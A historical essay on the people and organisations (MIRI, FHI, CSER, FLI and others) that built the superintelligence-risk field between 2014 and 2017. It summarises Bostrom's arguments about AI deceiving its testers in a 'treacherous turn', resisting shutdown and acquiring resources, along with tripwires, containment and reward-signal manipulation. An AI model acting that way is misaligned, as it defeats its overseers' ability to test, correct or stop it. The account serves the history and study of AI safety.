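# The organisations that campaigned on superintelligence risk, 2014–2017: who led them and how they coordinated

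## The people and institutions in place before 2014

Between 2014 and 2017 a few dozen people in Oxford, Cambridge, Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area turned the risk of superintelligent AI from a fringe concern into a funded field of research. They worked mainly through six organisations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Future of Life Institute, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the AI laboratory OpenAI. The six had no common leadership, but they shared donors, staff and advisers. MIRI, FHI and CSER existed before 2014, and many of the people who later funded or ran the other three already knew them.

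### Central ideas

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something weaker, an AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can do, unlike a chess program, which can do only one. AGI could lead to superintelligence through an "intelligence explosion", an idea the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines this as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. He also calls it a "singularity", the term from which MIRI took its original name. Good thought the first superintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

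Much of the later literature concerns that proviso. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, the paperclip maximiser thought experiment first appeared in a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach, people included, into paperclips or the means of making more, without needing any malice to do so. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced AI, malicious or not, would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal.

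An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. "Global catastrophic risk" is a wider term that also covers disasters from which civilisation could recover. Bostrom argues that the difference matters because of how many people could live in the future. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, the future holds 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so even a small reduction in its probability has a very large expected value. The conclusion depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist, and on whether anyone can tell which actions reduce the probability.

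Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, using evidence and argument, took this reasoning seriously. In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, published a list of the movement's four focus areas: poverty reduction, animal suffering, the long-term future, and the growth of effective altruism itself. Work on AI fell under the long-term future. This work became generally known as AI safety, meaning research to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. In the 2000s the more common term was "Friendly AI".

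### The Singularity Institute

That phrase came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who, as Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes, never attended college. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Until 2006 the institute's tax filings gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By then Yudkowsky had come to think that a superintelligent system could endanger humanity, and the institute turned its attention to that danger.

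The Singularity Institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and from 2006 ran the Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, helped pay for the conference. The *Timeline of AI safety* names him and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, as the key funders of this early period. The institute's budget was modest, at $541,080 for 2009, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

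By 2012 Muehlhauser was the institute's executive director, and Yudkowsky remained its leading thinker. That December the institute sold its name, web domain and Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and on 30 January 2013 it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In April Muehlhauser said MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI.

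### The Future of Humanity Institute

The subject had an academic base at Oxford, where Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about humanity's future. The fullest account of the institute is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, which matters more for his judgements of influence than for his dates and sums.

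FHI's initial money came from James Martin, through the Oxford school that then bore his name. He also argued for FHI when he visited the university. His school gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and a further £1.2 million for 2012–2014 under a programme on future technology. Up to 2016 the school supplied about 60 per cent of FHI's funds. Private donors gave about 20 per cent, and the reinsurance company Amlin gave the rest, for work on the risk models that insurers share.

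In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first major project, with European Union funding, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg quotes someone inside the institute as explaining that it didn't have enough unrestricted money from philanthropists, so its staff had to seek academic grants and do the less relevant research that came with them.

AI became a main subject almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), about the paths to superintelligence and the dangers it would bring. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. Dewey had been a research associate of the Singularity Institute.

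### Blogs, conferences and a centre in Cambridge

Dewey's move followed several years of contact. In November 2006 FHI had helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about rationality and the future that later became the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate. Yudkowsky wrote for it at length, and in February 2009 he used those posts to start LessWrong, a discussion forum. Its readers learned about both errors of reasoning and AI risk, and it became a main source of recruits for the Singularity Institute. Many of the institute's visiting fellows had first come across it through LessWrong. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote a chapter on AI for the book of that name, which Bostrom co-edited.

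FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. Attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had founded the AI company DeepMind the year before with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had earlier won a C$10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute. People building general AI were therefore already in contact with people worried about it three years before Google bought DeepMind. A second Winter Intelligence Conference followed in December 2012, alongside an academic conference on AGI that Oxford hosted. In September 2013 Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave the keynote at an FHI meeting on the philosophy and theory of AI.

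The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded CSER at Cambridge to study threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Sandberg dates it to 2012, and the *Timeline of AI safety* puts its launch in July 2013; the two dates may mark the founding and the start of work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator of FHI at Oxford, did much to get the centre going and became its founding executive director. Sandberg calls FHI and CSER "sibling institutes". CSER also shared a donor with the Singularity Institute in Berkeley, since Tallinn backed both.

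### GiveWell and the critique of 2012

Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends a few of them to donors. GiveWell had kept to areas such as international aid, but its readers repeatedly asked about the Singularity Institute. In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor (GiveWell, 2010). He planned to learn more and to attend that year's Singularity Summit.

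On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky asked Tallinn by telephone why he supported the institute. In the transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn admitted that he had limited knowledge of the institute's research. He thought its great service was pointing out the problem. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits", and with odds that high he preferred premature work to none. He wanted tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour strayed from expected norms. Karnofsky replied that this was like designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

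Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic a decade later, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they imagined, in which case trying to defuse it might set it off. He doubted that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to whatever people actually built.

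A year later, Karnofsky (2012) set out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong on 11 May. It became the forum's most-upvoted article to that point, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*. He began by restating the institute's argument. A computer vastly more intelligent than people might arrive within 20 to 100 years. It would act to maximise a "utility function", a formula that scores possible states of the world, and nobody could stop it. Human values are a tiny part of what such a formula could contain, so one designed without great care would probably be fatal. Someone therefore had to work out a theory of "Friendliness" in advance.

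Karnofsky's objections to this were threefold:

- Even a Friendly design would be extraordinarily dangerous. Suppose 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that a system was safe. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct them along the way.
- The institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action. A tool displays it, with the likely results and the alternatives, and a person decides. Google Maps works this way, and Karnofsky expected AGI to do so by default. A tool-AGI might even help people solve the problem of Friendliness.
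- The scenario needed too many specific things to happen. Specialised software might change the world so much before AGI arrived that present theory would be useless. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or close to meaningless.

Karnofsky was equally critical of the organisation itself. He said it had few impressive endorsements, and he suspected that even Thiel disagreed with its central claims and gave for other reasons, such as the Summit. In his view, its staff believed they were more rational than other people but had no achievements to show for it, and they spent much of their time on things other than AI. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. Karnofsky also rejected the argument that, with stakes so high, even a tiny chance of success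 would justify a donation. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk could put their money in a fund and wait for a better recipient. He did call reducing such risks a promising cause, and he thought well of the institute's new leadership.

Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism and largely accepted what it said about the institute's past competence. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) named three texts as the official answer. They came to 13,940 words, and Karnofsky had promised to read 50,000. Muehlhauser explained that two former employees had committed the theft, that the institute had won judgments ordering them to repay the money, and that staff had tightened the controls on its accounts. He defended the time spent on work other than research by arguing that a research team needed a few million dollars a year and a supply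 of able recruits, and that building a community was the way to get both.

Yudkowsky argued that a tool AI, a program that only makes suggestions, still needs a criterion for choosing which suggestion to make. If the criterion is how happy people are with the result, the program will search for ways to make them happy, whether or not those are good for them. If it recommends a DNA sequence as a cancer cure, people may be unable to check the claim. Building a safe tool would therefore require much the same experts as building a safe agent. He also denied that tools were the default, since cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, without asking anyone. Muehlhauser added that there were strong economic incentives to turn tools into agents.

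The cars and trading programs seriously weaken Karnofsky's claim that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. They don't refute his narrower point that designers could choose to keep a person between the calculation and the act. Neither man had a system to test this on. The dispute about the organisation had a clearer outcome, since its own director conceded much of the criticism. Karnofsky replied in the comments that the broader the mission an organisation claimed, the more impressive its team had to be.

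The two sides kept talking. On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky pressed Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on who at MIRI was doing what (Open Philanthropy, 2013). Yudkowsky's next task was to write up the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. The three met again on 16 January 2014 to discuss existential risk, because Muehlhauser had guessed Karnofsky's views incorrectly and wanted to know what they were. Karnofsky said he was interested in such risks but preferred to call them "global catastrophic risks" (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). In 2016, as head of Open Philanthropy, he made the risks of advanced AI one of its major priorities.

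## 2014: Bostrom's book, public warnings and the Future of Life Institute

The argument that Karnofsky had questioned in 2012 was hard to find in one place. MIRI (2013) acknowledged that some of it was available only in conversation with experts at MIRI or FHI, or was scattered through mailing-list archives. Bostrom set out the argument in a scholarly book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which Oxford University Press published in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. By then four scientists had warned about AI in the press, and a fourth organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had opened in the Boston area.

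### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom describes five routes to superintelligence. Programmers could build it as software. Engineers could scan a brain in fine detail and run a copy of it on a computer, a technique called whole brain emulation. Biologists could raise human intelligence, for instance by helping parents choose among embryos. The other two routes are implants that link brains to computers, and better networks and organisations that help people think together. He expects machines to go furthest in the end, because their hardware has much more room for improvement. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second.

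He does not predict a date. He cites surveys of AI experts whose combined median answer gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040, and he warns that the samples were small and possibly biased. He is more interested in how quickly a machine would then move far beyond human level. In his analysis this depends on two quantities:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

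Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human programmers. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

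Bostrom calls a rise that takes decades or centuries a slow takeoff, one that takes months or years a moderate takeoff, and one that takes minutes, hours or days a fast takeoff. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. After a fast takeoff, the leading project could be so far ahead that no rival could stop it, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage. Many systems and institutions would probably share power after a slow takeoff. No one could use the formula to predict which of these would happen, because nobody knew how recalcitrance changes near or above human level.

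A dominant machine's actions would depend on its goals. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent system could therefore have the sole final goal of counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi. If the thesis is true, nobody can assume that a system will have good values because it is intelligent, but it doesn't follow that designers would usually produce systems with bad ones.

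Bostrom bases his warning on the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which develops Omohundro's 2008 argument that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones. The intermediate goals he lists are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own intelligence, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. A machine whose only goal was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, would benefit from more computing power, so it would have a reason to turn the whole Earth into computer hardware. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

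Testing might not reveal the problem. While a machine was still weak, it could work out that people would release it if it cooperated, and keep cooperating until they could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in the laboratory is poor evidence of good goals once a system understands that people are testing it.

The control problem is how the people who build the first superintelligence can make sure that it does what they want. Bostrom divides the possible solutions into two groups:

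- Capability control limits what the system can do. Its builders could seal it off from the outside world, or fit tripwires like those Tallinn had described to Karnofsky in 2011. Bostrom expects such limits to be temporary at best, since people would be trying to contain something cleverer than themselves.
- Motivation selection gives the system goals that make it safe to release. Writing the goals down directly is likely to go wrong. A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom therefore favours specifying a procedure by which the machine works out what to value. His main example is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

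Bostrom doesn't think that the tool AI Karnofsky had favoured would avoid the problem, for reasons close to those Yudkowsky gave in 2012.

The urgency of Bostrom's case depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. If machines improve slowly, engineers have a better chance of finding a bad goal in a weak system and correcting it before they build a stronger one. Bostrom thinks even this might fail because of the treacherous turn, but that requires a machine that can already deceive its makers. He admits in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong, and from 2015 several AI researchers and social critics disputed some of the central ones.

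### What Bostrom recommended

The book begins with a fable, which Ough (2025) retells in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on the history of FHI. Some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them build nests. A sparrow called Scronkfinkle wants to learn how to tame an owl first, but the others don't listen. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

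Bostrom doubts that anyone can prevent a technology as useful as AI from arriving eventually, but he thinks people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argues that they should speed up the ones that reduce existential risk and slow down the ones that increase it. By this standard, work on the control problem should stay ahead of work on making machines more intelligent.

Competition makes that harder, because a team that skimps on safety can overtake one that does not. Armstrong, Bostrom and their colleague Carl Shulman had modelled such a race at FHI in 2013. In their model, adding teams made a disaster more likely. Giving the teams more information about each other's progress did too, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind is tempted to take more risks. Bostrom therefore recommended collaboration, preferably starting early, before anyone knows who is ahead.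 It would reduce the pressure to hurry, let teams share ideas about safety, and make it easier to spread the benefits.

He proposed the "common good principle" as a basis for this: anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for the good of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. It could start as a voluntary moral commitment and turn into more specific rules later. A company could, for example, promise to share out any profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. Because such a promise costs a company almost nothing when it is made, it is easy to adopt, but outsiders have little reason to trust it.

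For the immediate future, Bostrom recommended strategic analysis, to find the considerations that matter most, and building up a group of capable people and donors who took the problem seriously. The second recommendation is close to what people in these organisations call field-building, which means creating a research field by funding it, recruiting people, bringing them together and giving the subject legitimacy. Several of the organisations had already started doing this.

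### From philosophy to the newspapers

The best-known warning of that spring, published before Bostrom's book, was an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics. The Huffington Post carried it on 19 April 2014, and The Independent ran it on 1 May under a headline that named only Hawking of the four. *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, prompted the article. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. They cited self-driving cars, a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri as early results of an arms race in information technology.

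A blog post of 22 April, *We should take Skynet seriously*, reproduced the four scientists' comparison of AI to an alien arrival. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, the scientists wrote, people would not just promise to leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how people were treating AI. They added that few people did serious research on the problem outside small non-profit institutes, and named CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), MIRI and FLI. FHI quoted that sentence on its website.

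Hawking, Tegmark and Russell had close ties to the institutes named in their article. All three sat on CSER's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty. Tegmark was also a founder of FLI and had written a paper with Bostrom in 2005 on the likelihood of a doomsday catastrophe. The article is therefore better evidence of how well connected the institutes had become than of independent scientific support for them.

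*Superintelligence* reached 17th place on the New York Times list of best-selling science books for August 2014. Several reviewers found it hard to read, but most took it seriously. Clive Cookson complained in the Financial Times that the language was sometimes opaque, but was convinced that society should start thinking about how to give future machines good values. The Economist's reviewer thought the book valuable even though much of it was speculation built on plausible conjecture. In the Guardian, Caspar Henderson pointed out that even the most sophisticated existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense, and that expectations of machines overtaking people had already proved wrong in the 1960s. He still thought it unwise to rule out the possibility.

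Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, did more than any reviewer to make Bostrom's book famous. In early August he recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October, at a symposium at MIT, he called AI probably the biggest existential threat, compared developing it to summoning a demon, and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. On 2 December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He was answering a question about his new communication system, which used a simple form of AI. He said the primitive forms built so far had been very useful, but a more advanced AI might redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up.

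In March 2015 Bill Gates said he would highly recommend the book. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and co-founded OpenAI later that year, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI, as Ough recounts.

Musk and Hawking were not AI researchers and added little to the argument, but they brought it a far larger audience. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) counted more than 1,000 media pieces about its research in 2014 and called Bostrom's book the highlight of its year. According to Sandberg, FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. It is hard to establish how much of the wider attention was due to the book. Musk recommended it by name, but the Huffington Post article came out more than two months before the book did.

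### The Future of Life Institute

Before he helped to found FLI, Tegmark visited MIRI with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, while promoting his book *Our Mathematical Universe*. He said he was thinking of spending more time on existential risk and asked how he could help. Someone at MIRI later recalled asking for something more modest than FLI, a new organisation at MIT with a stellar advisory board.

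Tegmark led the new organisation. An early version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* describes the other founders as they were at the time:

- Jaan Tallinn, who had already co-founded CSER.
- Viktoriya Krakovna, a graduate student at Harvard who had won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz.
- Meia Chita-Tegmark, a graduate student at Boston University.

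Sources disagree about when they founded it. Wikipedia gives March 2014, while the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* puts both the founding and the launch in May. The founders probably set up the organisation in March and presented it to the public in May. The April article supports this, since it mentions FLI a month before the launch. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* also lists a founding in March and a launch in May, but its March date comes from Wikipedia, so it isn't independent confirmation.

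FLI launched in a lecture hall at MIT on the evening of 24 May. Tegmark's *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014) describes a panel on the benefits and risks of future technology, chaired by the actor Alan Alda. The geneticists George Church and Ting Wu covered synthetic biology and personal genetics, and the economist Andrew McAfee covered the wealth and inequality that new technology might bring. Wilczek discussed near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn discussed long-term AI. FLI's scope was thus wider than AI from the start. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quotes FLI's mission to support research and initiatives "for safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future".

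The Future of Life Institute says that it was run entirely by volunteers at first and that Krakovna coordinated them. Scientists and members of the local rationalist community, many of whom knew of existential risk from LessWrong, met to suggest projects, and smaller groups then worked on them. The ideas ranged from improving Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk to bringing AI researchers together to write safety guidelines. Tallinn and Matt Wage, a donor from the effective altruism movement, provided the initial money.

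The advisory board attracted more attention than the volunteers. It included Hawking, Russell and Church, as well as Alda and the actor Morgan Freeman, both of whom Tegmark already knew. When a reader asked why Freeman was on a *scientific* advisory board, Krakovna answered that he was an experienced science communicator who could advise on outreach. Members who lived nearby came to FLI's meetings, and some others helped with projects remotely. By 2017, according to Wikipedia, the board had 14 members, including Musk, and 13 of them were men.

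### Who did what

FLI's arrival suited MIRI, which had been looking for others to take over its publicity. In 2013 MIRI had decided to do less public outreach, partly because FHI and CSER had the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge, which MIRI said it could not match. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (June 2014), MIRI left most outreach to FHI, CSER, FLI and Russell, and most strategy research to FHI, with help from CSER and FLI if they hired researchers. MIRI would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Krakovna likewise said that FLI would do less research than FHI or CSER and more outreach, using its volunteers and its contacts at Harvard and MIT.

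FHI supplied the arguments, MIRI worked on technical problems, and FLI brought people together and publicised the issue. CSER also did some publicity. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) describes this as each organisation using its comparative advantage, but adds that the real division was more complicated. FHI produced some technical research in 2014, while MIRI continued to do some outreach and hosted Bostrom at Berkeley on his book tour.

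The arrangement helped MIRI recruit. It had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015, and about 85 people had attended workshops that local groups ran with its support. MIRI found Bostrom's book useful for explaining to possible recruits why the field should exist. MIRI was still small, however. It raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and its head judged that the research programme had grown less than he had hoped, mainly because MIRI had too few staff to run new recruitment projects.

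Having several organisations with the same donors and advisers had a drawback. When Krakovna announced FLI online, one reader said that four closely connected bodies working on existential risk ought to debate each other's conclusions, whereas FLI seemed to be promoting conclusions the others had already reached. Krakovna asked what the reader expected them to disagree about. The reader didn't know, but thought intelligent outsiders were unlikely to share all of MIRI's views, and asked whether FLI would work with people who disagreed.

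AI researchers were the most important group outside the campaign. After the publicity and Russell's conversations at conferences, MIRI heard that some of them were beginning to accept that the problem was important and to ask what they and their students could do about it. In January 2015 FLI brought many AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss that question.

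## January 2015: the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people came. Within two weeks FLI had an open letter signed by many leading AI researchers, a long document on research priorities, and a promise of $10 million from Elon Musk.

### The meeting

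The organisers wanted the people building AI to talk to each other and to experts in economics, law and ethics. Together they were to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee of 11, most of whom worked in AI. The committee included Russell, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind. Tegmark was the only member from FLI. Tallinn paid for the conference and CSER helped to organise it, according to CSER (2015).

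*The Future of AI* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, lists the guests with biographies. They included the presidents of two major bodies in the field, Thomas Dietterich of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and Francesca Rossi of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Google sent its general counsel and researchers including Ilya Sutskever. Economists, philosophers, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission and investors from Founders Fund also attended, as did Howie Lempel, who was investigating global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy. The organisations that had campaigned on superintelligence risk for years were well represented. Of the 79 people named in the group photograph, about 20 worked for FHI, MIRI, CSER or FLI or had founded one of them.

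FLI kept journalists out and did not make the conference public until it was over. Nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. FLI did this to make the discussions candid, though Robohub (2015), a robotics news site, commented that some people would call the meeting "secretive". Most speakers later posted their slides. The discussions are known only from participants' accounts, and the fullest of these come from people who already worked on AI risk.

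The programme had five sessions of three hours each. Saturday began with an overview and ended with the effects of AI on jobs and wealth. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University discussed how and when someone might create human-level AI. The organisers left all questions about such a machine's goals for a four o'clock session that afternoon called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave the talks, and Legg and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Monday morning covered law and ethics. Small groups had time to talk on the beach on both weekend afternoons.

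Nate Soares succeeded Muehlhauser as MIRI's head in June 2015. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he recalled stepping off the plane ready to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. Instead, he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". Much of the Future of Humanity Institute's research staff also attended, and the institute was pleased that AI researchers were increasingly accepting work it had promoted for years.

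The participants did not think that the danger was close. According to an article on the news site Pressenza, most AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, but the article gives no figures. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), wrote that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away and possibly centuries. He argued that people would need that time to prepare.

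### The wording of the letter

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI wrote the first drafts of both the letter and the research document. The letter was already circulating at the conference, where participants could sign it. It appears on FLI's website as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and has four paragraphs. The first two describe recent progress in AI, such as speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, and its possible benefits, including the end of disease and poverty. The third recommends more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and the fourth adds that researchers can begin this work now.

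"Beneficial" here means good for society, and "robust" means that people can count on the benefits. The letter puts it more simply: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Someone worried about superintelligence could agree with that, and so could an engineer worried about faulty brakes in a self-driving car. The letter's four paragraphs do not use the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence", and the strongest warning in them is about "potential pitfalls".

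Bloomberg reported that Tegmark wanted to find common ground between people who considered superintelligence an existential risk and people who thought one-sided press coverage was giving the AI field a bad name. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, was in the second group and signed the open letter.

### The research priorities

The longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), has a short-term part and a long-term part. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted it with major input from János Kramár and Richard Mallah of FLI.

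The short-term part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" starts with economics. It calls for forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and when, and for studies of policies that might help, such as a basic income. Under law and ethics, it asks who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, it says, carmakers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. It also asks whether a ban on autonomous weapons, the subject of a separate FLI letter that July, could be defined and enforced.

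The rest of the short-term part is about computer science and has four headings, which the drafters use again for the long term:

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car meets its specification | Proving that a system will stay reliable after it has modified itself many times |
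| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and cleans it up again | A system that manipulates its own reward signal |
| Security | How can people prevent deliberate manipulation by outsiders? | Software flaws such as the "Heartbleed" bug | Containing a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Handing a car back from the computer to the driver | A system that avoids shutdown |

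Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A proof that a system is safe has this form:

if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ

Even if the proof is correct, the system may still be harmful, because the assumptions φ may be false in the real world or the requirements ψ may not be what people want. The vacuum cleaner is an example of the second problem. It cleans up as much dirt as possible, as its designers asked, but they should have asked for a clean floor. Mathematics can't rule out this kind of mistake, because there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

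The long-term part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" deals with systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and much of it comes from the organisations' own work. Under "control", it takes up Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about self-preservation and the pursuit of resources. It recommends research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being switched off or changed. The term comes from a paper by three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Under "verification", it describes a problem that MIRI was working on. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that another system much like itself is reliable, so a machine would have trouble verifying its own successor. The paper overlaps with MIRI's work because MIRI had prepared a set of papers on its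 technical agenda for the conference.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses the intelligence explosion at the very end of its section on control, mostly by quoting others. It quotes a panel that the AAAI convened in 2008–09, whose members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion but wanted more research. The sentence about superintelligences that could threaten humanity is a quotation from Eric Horvitz.

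They argued that such research was worth funding even if superintelligence was unlikely. A small but real probability would justify "a modest investment", just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. They also pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument is strong for the few million dollars then at issue, but it does not show how large the probability is, which Karnofsky and MIRI had disagreed about.

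Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published a revised version under the same title in *AI Magazine* that winter. Some people had called their agenda "anti-AI", and they vigorously rejected the description.

### Signatures and headlines

On 11 January, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatories, nearly all of them AI scientists or people working on AI safety. By the next day, when newspapers reported the letter, it had more than 150. The Future of Humanity Institute later counted more than 5,000, and the FLI page eventually showed 11,251.

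The later totals are weak evidence of opinion among AI researchers, because people outside the field could sign. The editor of *AI Magazine*, which reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), noted that the signatories included artists, film-makers, students and health-care professionals. In a LessWrong discussion, *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, one reader wondered whether members should sign en masse, or whether that would make them look overexcited just as serious people were starting to pay attention.

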